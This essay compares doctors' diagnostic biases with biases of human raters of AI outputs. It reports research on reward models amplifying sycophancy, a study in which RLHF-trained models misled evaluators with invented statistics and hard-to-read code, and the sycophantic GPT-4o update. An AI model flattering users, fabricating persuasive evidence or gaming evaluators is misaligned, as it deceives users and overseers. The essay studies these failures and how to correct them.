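What makes a symptom attract too much weight may be how typical it is of the disease. Mullainathan and Obermeyer borrow a model of stereotyping in which the doctor's estimate of the risk is

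P(blockage given symptom) × g(P(symptom given blockage) / P(symptom given no blockage))

where g is an increasing function. The first term is the correct answer, and it already takes the ratio in the second term into account. A doctor who followed this formula would in effect count the ratio twice. The data fit this account fairly well. Doctors tested the patients with the most typical symptoms 16.2 points more often than their risk justified, an effect as large as moving a patient from the middle of the risk ranking to the 98th percentile. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call their evidence on psychology suggestive, since doctors may have reacted to things that the records leave out. Over-testing and under-testing themselves are not peculiar to one hospital, and they also appeared in insurance data on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients.

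These errors meet the first two conditions for an exploitable error, because doctors on average share them and they vary with the case. A patient could exploit them, though a disease can't. For example, a patient who wanted a heart test could improve their chances by mentioning chest pain. Training puts a language model in the position of a patient who returns thousands of times and repeats whatever worked. If an algorithm can use hospital records to find the features that sway doctors too much, a training process may find similar features in thousands of evaluators' choices.

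### What sways evaluators

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) made a similar comparison for people who rate AI outputs. One group of crowdworkers gave overall scores to 900 outputs. Another marked specific faults in them, such as false claims, repetition or a refusal to answer. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of fault lowered the overall score. Refusals, which are easy to spot, lowered it most, and much more than false claims or distortions of the source text, which take effort to check.

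In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and hid this instruction from the evaluators. They compared the crowdworkers' reports with their own careful annotations of a sample. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' own annotations were not an entirely neutral standard, but this is still good evidence that tone affects how many faults people report. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall score, which is harder to interpret because good answers may simply sound more confident.

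The evidence that evaluators favour longer answers is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones. This average can hide larger effects in both directions, since evaluators may reward padding in some answers and penalise it in others. Longer answers may also deserve to win if they contain more useful information. Hosking and colleagues cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. That study attributed the preference to ChatGPT's chatty, wordy style, but the wordiness also made the answers longer, so the effects of style and length are hard to separate.

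The effect of polish is also hard to separate from the effect of content. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged annotations by a human and by an AI system. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally often, but when asked which set they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI system's and 23.4% the human's. The paper attributes the gap to style and structure, which is plausible, but the study did not vary style while keeping content fixed. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, likewise warns about its own data that users may favour answers that are longer, more confident or fuller of emojis, and that a fast response may seem more reliable. It does not measure these effects.

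The best-studied preference is for agreement. A model that tells users what they want to hear is called *sycophantic*. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), early work by Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views. This preference isn't necessarily an error, because the user may be right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to assess whether users' claims were valid and how far each response endorsed them, across three datasets of human choices. The grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment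 recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response to the less agreeable one.

| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
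| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it concerns claims that deserved agreement. But Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently when they vote for their favourite answer than when researchers ask them to think about values. If so, developers can reduce this error by changing how they collect judgements. But the datasets also contain different questions and responses, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the instructions mattered.

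### How training can amplify a weak preference

A preference can be weak in the data and still have a large effect on the trained model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect from the reweighting by e^(λ × score) described earlier, in which λ grows with optimisation pressure. Suppose that before training a share p of the model's responses to some prompt agree with a user's false belief. Training then changes that share by

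p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(λ × score) among the agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average among the others, and Z is the average over all responses.

In the HH-RLHF data, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time, excluding ties, which corresponds to a lead of 0.35 points in a reward model's score. Suppose that 20% of responses agree with the user's false belief before training, that each of these has this lead, and that the responses are otherwise equal. After training, the share that agree rises to 26% at λ = 1 and to 60% at λ = 5. These numbers are only an illustration, since much of the lead in the real data comes from claims that deserved agreement.

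The formula also implies that training will amplify sycophancy very little if the model almost never agrees with the false belief to begin with, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. But sycophancy can grow even if agreeing responses score lower on average. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptionally persuasive agreeing responses can be enough when λ is large. In their computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found gaps in favour of agreement on a substantial share of prompts.

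### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder to catch. They used two tasks for which they could establish the right answer.

The first task, QuALITY, consists of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The second task, APPS, consists of programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run the program and write tests. In both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct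 judgements.

Wen and colleagues started with models of about seven billion parameters that had already learned to imitate good answers. For QuALITY, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For APPS, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this substitute and human judgements (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two humans' judgements (0.63).

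Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. With the Chatbot Arena reward, for example, accuracy on QuALITY fell from about 52% to about 50%. But evaluators approved more of the outputs than before.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, Chatbot Arena reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' accuracy | 57.1% → 41.5% | 59.2% → 51.8% | 68.7% → 54.3% |
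| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row is the evaluators' miss rate, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate because they count approval as the positive result. They calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Their summary reports increases of 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators approved wrong outputs about 60% more often on both datasets. With the task-specific reward, they approved more than half of the wrong outputs.

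Laziness does not explain the result, since evaluators used their full three minutes on QuALITY, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible evaluators do not explain it either, because error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each of the three setups.

The outputs suggest that training made the models' errors harder to detect. Before training, the QuALITY model's arguments sometimes favored one answer at the start and the other at the end. Afterwards its wrong arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests,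 which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

### Doubts about the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) re-examined the code and weakens these findings. The code cut each QuALITY passage off after a few hundred tokens, which left the model too little information to answer the question in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models did not see the passage at all, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded good. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly.

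When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. On APPS, the original set-up truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or the version with the task-specific reward.

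They also did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the corrected training makes the remaining wrong answers more convincing. Even if it does, higher accuracy could outweigh the effect. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so if evaluators missed wrong answers at the rates in the table (46.7% before training and 70.2% after), they would approve about 20 wrong answers out of every 100 answers after training, down from 24.

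Wen and colleagues replied that they left the passages out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source in the time they have. Their paper doesn't mention this choice and presents the set-up as ordinary training. The criticism of the paper's main claim, that normal practice produces the effect, therefore seems right. The experiment still supports a narrower claim, that training can make errors more persuasive to real people when the people or models giving the rewards can't check the answer. AISI's research agenda addresses a similar situation, where the model knows more about the task than its judges do.

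### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, a preference for agreement caused trouble in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable responses, but it changed several things at once and gives no separate estimate for each. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused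 too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the problem. The new model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied on much the same kind of judgement as the ratings used in training, so it could not correct an error that both groups of users shared. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings are good.

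### Statistical decision rules

Medicine usually addresses badly weighted evidence with a rule that sets in advance which facts count and by how much. The HEART score for patients with chest pain, for example, gives up to two points each for history, ECG, age, risk factors and level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The total indicates how urgently the patient needs further tests.

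In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's conservative simulation, using their much more complex algorithm would cut the hospital's tests by 47%, but 29% of the remaining tests would be on patients whom doctors currently leave untested. The cost per year of life saved would fall from about $90,000 to about $59,000. Persuading doctors to test less would reduce testing without making them better at choosing whom to test. On the highest-testing shifts, doctors tested 3.0% of the lowest-risk patients and 32.3% of the highest-risk patients. On the lowest-testing shifts, they tested 0.4% and 5.8%.

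These gains come from a simulation, and no doctor in the study used the algorithm. The ECG results also show the danger of trusting a rule that lacks information doctors have. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore suggest combining predictions with doctors' judgement instead of replacing it. The evidence also doesn't settle how complex a good rule needs to be. In the heart data the doctors' reasoning was too simple, whereas an older view, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer associate with the psychologists Dawes, Faust and Meehl, is that people's reasoning is too complicated and that simple formulas beat it.

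For AI evaluation, the medical evidence suggests asking evaluators to record separate facts, such as whether a cited article exists or whether a program handles empty input, and combining them with a formula. Developers would have to fit the formula to items whose correct answers are known. A reward model is also a statistical rule, but developers fit it to evaluators' choices, so it can reproduce their mistakes. Similarly, if Mullainathan and Obermeyer had fitted their algorithm to doctors' decisions instead of test results, it would have recommended too many tests for chest pain. The prediction that such a formula would help evaluators still needs testing.

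### Adjusting scores for length or style

If evaluators overvalue a known feature, a developer can subtract its estimated effect from the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing in training, which is a penalty on responses that agree with a false belief. In the HH-RLHF illustration above, the penalty would be 0.35 points, the same as the lead that agreeing responses had. To apply the penalty, the developer has to recognise which beliefs are false and which responses endorse them.

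Length is easier to measure, but correcting for it can still go wrong. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with an existing reward model and deducted points for every 100 tokens. At the heaviest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Neither change occurred without the penalty. Hedging adds length, and reward models tend to favour confident wording, so a length penalty can encourage overconfidence. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and response length would have thought the correction worked.

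Lamparth and colleagues prove that this problem affects any check on a fixed collection of outputs, even if the developer knows the true quality of every one. A correction can remove the influence of length from that collection, but its effect on the model depends on which new outputs the model starts producing, and the collection may contain few of those. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature or lowering quality. They recommend starting from at least two different models, examining what each produces after training, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy together. This would reveal a bias shifting among those three features, but not to a feature the developer doesn't measure.

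### Asking evaluators about specific faults

Another remedy is to replace the overall score with specific questions, such as whether the response contains a false claim. This should help with faults that evaluators can see but tend to discount. Specific questions don't remove the bias, though. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were answering a question of this kind when they missed errors in assertive answers.

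An evaluator's general opinion of a response can also affect their ratings of specific qualities. To check that people were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Evaluators correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though they had been told to judge facts independently of the request. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression affected the other ratings, an effect discussed in the next section. They suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained evaluators as partial remedies, but did not test them.

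The choice of scoring criteria can itself introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony into scoring criteria, then trained a small model on the scores. Criteria that emphasised these values led to inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than criteria that played them down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A developer who adds a criterion for warmth should therefore check how it affects honesty.

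### Telling the model who is judging

The remedies so far are meant to improve the score. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) leave the flawed score in place and tell the model about the flaw. Each training example comes with a description of its evaluator, such as how easily that evaluator gives in to a user. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training, in the hope that the model has learned to connect its behaviour to the description and will produce what the better evaluator would want.

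In one experiment, the model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for agreeing, depending on how suggestible the simulated evaluator was. Without a description of the evaluator, agreeing with a wrong answer earned about as many points on average as correcting it, so the model had little reason to be honest. Models trained without descriptions agreed with wrong answers 47.9% of the time. Models trained with accurate descriptions did so 21.6% of the time when they were then shown a description of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. Random descriptions didn't help, which suggests that the content of the descriptions mattered. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the method worked in six of them and failed in three.

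In the other experiment, a model was trained on politically slanted articles with accurate labels for their slant. When it was then given the label "unbiased", it was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The labels undid only part of the damage, since the original model had scored 82.0% before any training on slanted articles, though it also refused to answer more often. The grader was an AI system from the same family as the one that wrote the articles, which may have affected the scores.

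Harris and colleagues acknowledge that both tests are small and artificial. In both, the researchers had created the bias themselves and could describe it accurately. A developer with real evaluators would first have to discover what sways them and how much this varies from one evaluator to another. The model can also easily work out the right answer to an addition problem. On a harder problem, a description of an ideal evaluator would help little if the model did not know which answer was right.

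## First impressions, and whether reflection and checklists correct them

When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers a response written for a different prompt, the crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in it. Doctors can likewise let an early impression affect how they interpret later information. Medical researchers have several overlapping terms for this, and one patient's case illustrates the main ones.

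### From "heart failure" to tuberculosis

Mull, Reilly and Myers (2015), in *An elderly woman with ‘heart failure’*, describe a woman who came to an emergency department with a cough, weight loss and two months of worsening breathlessness. She spoke only Spanish, and her son, who gave her history without an interpreter, was unsure which medicines she took. A blood marker of strain on the heart was high, and a trainee radiologist thought her chest X-ray showed congested blood vessels, a sign of heart failure. The emergency doctor ordered a drug that removes fluid and handed her over to the night doctor as a patient with worsening heart failure, although nobody had confirmed that she had heart failure.

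The handover is an example of *framing*, in which the way someone presents a case influences how others judge it. The ward's doctors then listed heart failure as her problem and gave no alternatives. Mull and colleagues call this *anchoring*, which means relying too much on early information and adjusting too little when more arrives. *Availability*, the tendency to think a diagnosis likely because examples come easily to mind, may also have contributed, since hospital doctors often see heart failure.

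Her cough and breathlessness persisted. On the third day two junior doctors suggested a lung disease, but their senior dismissed the idea and they dropped it. This is *premature closure*, failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a diagnosis. On the fourth day her old medication lists arrived and showed she had been taking infliximab, which suppresses the immune system. A heart scan from the first day, which had been lost in a queue of unread scans, turned out to be normal. A more detailed chest scan showed countless tiny nodules. She had tuberculosis throughout her lungs, and she died about two weeks after treatment began.

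An interpreter or a prompt reading of the heart scan might have corrected the diagnosis sooner, so the doctors' reasoning was only part of the problem. Mull and colleagues also knew how the case ended when they named the biases in it. The case illustrates the terms, but it can't show that the words "heart failure" caused the error. Researchers would need to compare similar patients with and without that label to show this.

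### Heart failure in the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) made such a comparison in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, using 108,019 visits to 104 emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. All the patients had heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can be fatal.

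Before a doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. In 4.1% of visits, the nurse mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). The other notes recorded shortness of breath without mentioning heart failure. Ly and colleagues adjusted for age, severity of heart failure and several risk factors for blood clots, and in effect compared patients who saw the same doctor.

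| | Note mentions heart failure | Note doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Doctors tested patients for clots about a third less often when the nurse's note mentioned heart failure. Less testing would have been right if those patients were less likely to have a clot, but over the next 30 days doctors found clots about equally often in both groups. This estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval allows for clots to have been up to about a fifth rarer when the note mentioned heart failure. Even that difference would be smaller than the drop in testing.

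Patients whose nurses mentioned heart failure in their notes tended to have had it longer and to have fewer risk factors for clots. The records also leave out some signs that a doctor would notice, such as swollen legs. Patients who told the nurse that their heart failure had got worse may also have told the doctor, who could then have been responding to the patient rather than the note. Ly and colleagues can't rule this out. In either case, an early explanation seems to have made doctors less likely to look for another.

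The harm was probably small. The note mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits, so a difference of 0.15 percentage points amounts to roughly seven clots that doctors found later than they might have. Even when the note didn't mention heart failure, emergency departments diagnosed only about a fifth of the clots found within 30 days. Ly and colleagues also think that anchoring explains only a small part of the delay in diagnosing clots.

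Researchers can avoid the problem of nurses choosing the frame by assigning it themselves. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, a 2025 experiment that did this, found that the frame affected both whether participants thought of a particular diagnosis and whether they listed it first. The experiment did not test this on real patients.

### Recently seen cases

In the best-known experiment on availability, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Mamede, van Gog and colleagues in Rotterdam asked 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) to evaluate the diagnoses of six written cases. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had a different cause. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the similar cases and 2.19 on the other four. They also gave the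 earlier diagnosis, which was now wrong, twice as often when they had recently seen it.

First-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the others. With only 18 residents in each year, either result could be partly due to chance, and there was no effect across the whole group.

Even reading about a disease may cause the error. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read the Wikipedia article on one of two diseases. Six hours later, in a seemingly unrelated study, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other.

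Later attempts have been less successful. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) used much the same method with 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States. Seeing a similar case first did not make residents significantly more likely to give its diagnosis. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) also found no overall effect among 62 residents, but it did find a difference between those who knew the diseases well and those who didn't. A recent case can clearly mislead doctors, but the effect is not reliable enough to predict how often this happens in a hospital.

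### Why estimates of bias vary so much

*Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 studies covering 6,810 physicians. In the three studies that examined the most biases, reported rates ranged from 5.9% to 87.8% for anchoring and from 7.8% to 75.6% for availability.

These ranges are too wide to be useful as estimates, partly because the three studies measured different things. In one, trainees wrote about their own past mistakes. In another, researchers watched anaesthetists handle simulated emergencies, and in the third, pathologists diagnosed skin samples. Saposnik and colleagues rated 12 of the 20 studies as low quality, and only six of the 20 used real-life material such as patient encounters or pathology images. They conclude that the true rate of these biases among doctors is not yet known.

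Medical research therefore gives developers no figure they can use for how often evaluators anchor. The figure would depend on the task anyway, because a misleading summary matters more when checking the work takes an hour than when it takes ten seconds.

### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about why doctors keep wrong first impressions. Some, including Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician whose definitions Mull and colleagues use, emphasise biased thinking. On this view, people reason in two ways, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. Fast thinking usually works, but it relies on shortcuts that sometimes mislead, and an error occurs when slow thinking doesn't correct it. Others, including Geoffrey Norman, who studies clinical reasoning, think missing knowledge matters more, because thinking for longer won't help a doctor who doesn't know which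 findings separate two similar diseases.

The most cited evidence for biased thinking is *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), a review of 100 diagnostic errors by internists, 33 of which involved a death. The review drew on records and, where possible, interviews with the doctors, and it identified 548 contributing factors. Problems in the doctors' thinking contributed to 74% of the errors, and organisational problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the most common cause, and faulty or inadequate knowledge was rare.

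In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* (Watari, Tokuda and colleagues, 2022), 130 doctors recalled their most memorable mistake and considered whether any of ten biases had contributed. They blamed anchoring in 60% of cases and premature closure in 58.5%.

But in both studies people were explaining cases they already knew had gone wrong. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked through a case and pick out biases from a list. The physicians found an average of 3.45 biases when the outcome implied that the doctor had been wrong, as it did in half the cases, and 1.75 when it implied that the doctor had been right. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present, with kappas between 0 and 0.044.

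This weakens the case built on error reviews. Graber and colleagues looked only at errors, so their 74% has no baseline. Some of the same flaws might have turned up in cases where the doctor was right. It also seems hard to tell afterward whether a doctor stopped too early because of a bias or because they didn't know what else to consider.

Ly and colleagues' findings are better evidence for bias because they don't depend on anyone's explanation of an error. Their analysis compares visits to the same doctor, whose knowledge of blood clots doesn't change with the words in a triage note, so missing knowledge alone can't explain why testing fell. It may still explain why some doctors are easier to mislead than others. The two most informative experiments on knowledge examined this question.

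In the study of 62 residents, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues first tried to mislead the residents with look-alike cases, then tested how well they knew the findings that distinguish the diseases. Residents had at most two seconds to decide whether a finding belonged to a disease. The half with less of this knowledge gave the tempting wrong diagnosis an average of 0.97 times in four look-alike cases, compared with 0.35 times for the half with more. The two halves had similar experience and took about the same time. They also gave that diagnosis about equally often when no recent case had misled them, so the better-informed half wasn't simply better at everything.

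The other experiment changed what doctors knew. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, trained 91 Brazilian residents for two hours, either on diseases that cause jaundice or on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. For each practice case, the residents listed evidence for and against several diagnoses, identified the findings that best distinguished them, and compared their lists with those of experts. A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of hepatitis or of inflammatory bowel disease, then tested all the residents on three cases of other diseases that resembled each one. The table gives average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, rearranged by the diseases each resident had trained on.

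| | After a misleading case | Without a misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on these diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the other diseases | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Everyone had practised the same method of comparing diagnoses, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.24 came from practice with the relevant diseases rather than from a general habit of careful thinking. The gap between 0.41 and 0.36 was not statistically significant, so the training seems to have helped mainly against the misleading case. The trial tested only two groups of diseases, on paper and a week later. Many of the same researchers worked on both of these experiments and on Staal and colleagues' study, so confirmation by other researchers would be valuable.

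These results suggest that the two accounts are partly compatible, since an early impression can bias doctors while specific knowledge helps them resist it. But a developer would act on them differently. If biased thinking is the main problem, evaluators need general training in judgement, which should protect them whether they are checking code or medical advice. If missing knowledge is the main problem, the developer should recruit people who know the subject, because a programmer who resists a misleading summary of code may still fall for one of a contract. A developer could test which problem matters more by giving the same evaluators misleading summaries in their own field and in another.

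The medical trials favour fairly narrow subject knowledge. A useful exercise for evaluators would pair sound outputs with similar-looking faulty ones, such as a citation that supports a claim and a real citation on the same topic that doesn't. The Brazilian results imply that practice with faulty citations would do little to help evaluators check code. Since training a model can change which faults it produces, developers would have to keep the exercises up to date.

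### Training in biases

Courses on bias explain fast and slow thinking, define the common biases and suggest ways to resist them. According to Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, such courses have made doctors more aware of biases but have largely failed to improve their diagnoses. Error rates stayed the same in the studies that measured them, but many studies measured only whether doctors could define the biases or felt they had learned something.

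Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, reads the evidence differently, as mixed but tending to show a benefit across a variety of outcomes. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a study by Chew and colleagues in which final-year medical students who had learned about biases did better than a comparison group on five cases. But the study was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed from the start, and the researchers had built common biases into the cases. Students who have just heard a lecture on anchoring may look for it in a test and still miss it on a busy ward.

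In Zwaan and colleagues' experiment, physicians couldn't agree on which biases were present in written accounts, so they are unlikely to notice their own while they work. This may be why these courses struggle. A developer shouldn't count on an hour's lecture on cognitive bias to reduce evaluators' misses.

### Slowing down

A prompt designed to make doctors slow down made no difference to their accuracy in a randomised trial, according to *Diagnostic Reboot*. The prompt, "SLOW", was based on the idea that if hasty thinking causes errors, slowing down should reduce them. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* explains that the word itself is a reminder and each letter stands for a further prompt. Doctors are prompted to ask whether they are sure (S), look for what is lacking (L), consider the opposite (O) and think of the worst case (W).

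Other trials had similar results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one in which residents told to slow down took longer but were no more accurate. In another, emergency doctors and residents did no better when they worked slowly and without interruptions. A third used cases designed to mislead, and slowing down still didn't help.

Fast diagnoses are often right. Staal and colleagues found that residents took 115 seconds on average when they were right and 129 when they were wrong. The study compared each resident's right and wrong diagnoses, so the difference isn't due to better doctors being faster. But easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and more often diagnosed correctly, so the result doesn't show that speed is harmless. Trials in which doctors were told to slow down are better evidence of whether speed causes errors.

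Time still matters. Doctors in these trials generally had enough time to read the case, but evaluators may not have enough to review an output. A minute is too little to check a thousand lines of code, however carefully the evaluator thinks. Once evaluators have time for the necessary checks, more time probably won't help unless they know what to look for. Wen and colleagues' evaluators took slightly longer over the trained model's programs, yet approved more of the wrong ones.

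### Deliberate reflection

Deliberate reflection gives doctors specific steps to follow in the extra time. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes how the doctor reads the case, writes down a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it and the expected findings that are missing. The doctor then does the same for alternative diagnoses before choosing between them. The paper cites two reviews, by Lambe and colleagues and by Prakash and colleagues, that rank this among the most effective and consistent interventions that target doctors' thinking.

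In the 2010 Rotterdam experiment, reflection raised the second-year residents' score on the look-alike cases from 1.55 to 2.03 out of 4, and the first-year residents' from 2.03 to 2.31. However, every resident used the reflection procedure on cases they had already diagnosed quickly, and no one reread the cases without it, so some of the gain may have come from rereading alone.

*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019) compared medical students who reflected after a first diagnosis with students who did not. The 61 final-year students saw 12 photographs of skin diseases and had 30 seconds to give a first diagnosis for each. One group then spent three and a half minutes reflecting on the photograph, while the other looked for unrelated medical terms in a crossword. Both groups then gave a final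 diagnosis.

The reflection group ended with 49.7% correct and the crossword group with 38.4%. About half of this 11-point difference, which the abstract emphasises, existed before anyone had reflected, since the groups' first diagnoses were 46.0% and 40.5% correct. Reflection added 3.8 points, or about half a photograph out of 12, while the crossword group lost 2.1. The difference between these changes was statistically significant. But the researchers assigned whole groups of students by their current hospital rotation instead of randomising them individually, so stronger students in one rotation could have affected the result.

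Reflection may have helped mainly on the six easier photographs, where the reflection group was right 77% of the time and the crossword group 60%. On the six harder ones, the figures were 23% and 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern is what one would expect if reflection helps people use knowledge they already have, though the groups' unequal start complicates this comparison too.

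Some trials have found no benefit from reflection. In Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, 186 students diagnosed fictional cases from first impressions, with a short reflection exercise, or with a long one. Neither exercise made them more accurate. The students may have known too little for reflection to help, but students in the skin study did improve, which doesn't fit easily with that explanation. Taken together, the trials suggest that reflection often helps a little, and is most likely to help when the case is difficult for the doctor but not beyond them.

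This procedure would be easy to adapt to AI evaluation. An evaluator could record a first verdict, then list what supports it, what contradicts it and what a sound output would contain that this one lacks. The last item may be the most useful, because a model's summary rarely mentions what is missing. But reflection takes much longer than a first judgment. In the study by Costa Filho and colleagues, students spent seven times as long reflecting as they had spent on the first diagnosis. That would be too slow for a developer collecting hundreds of thousands of quick comparisons, but might be practical for auditing an agent before release.

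### Checklists

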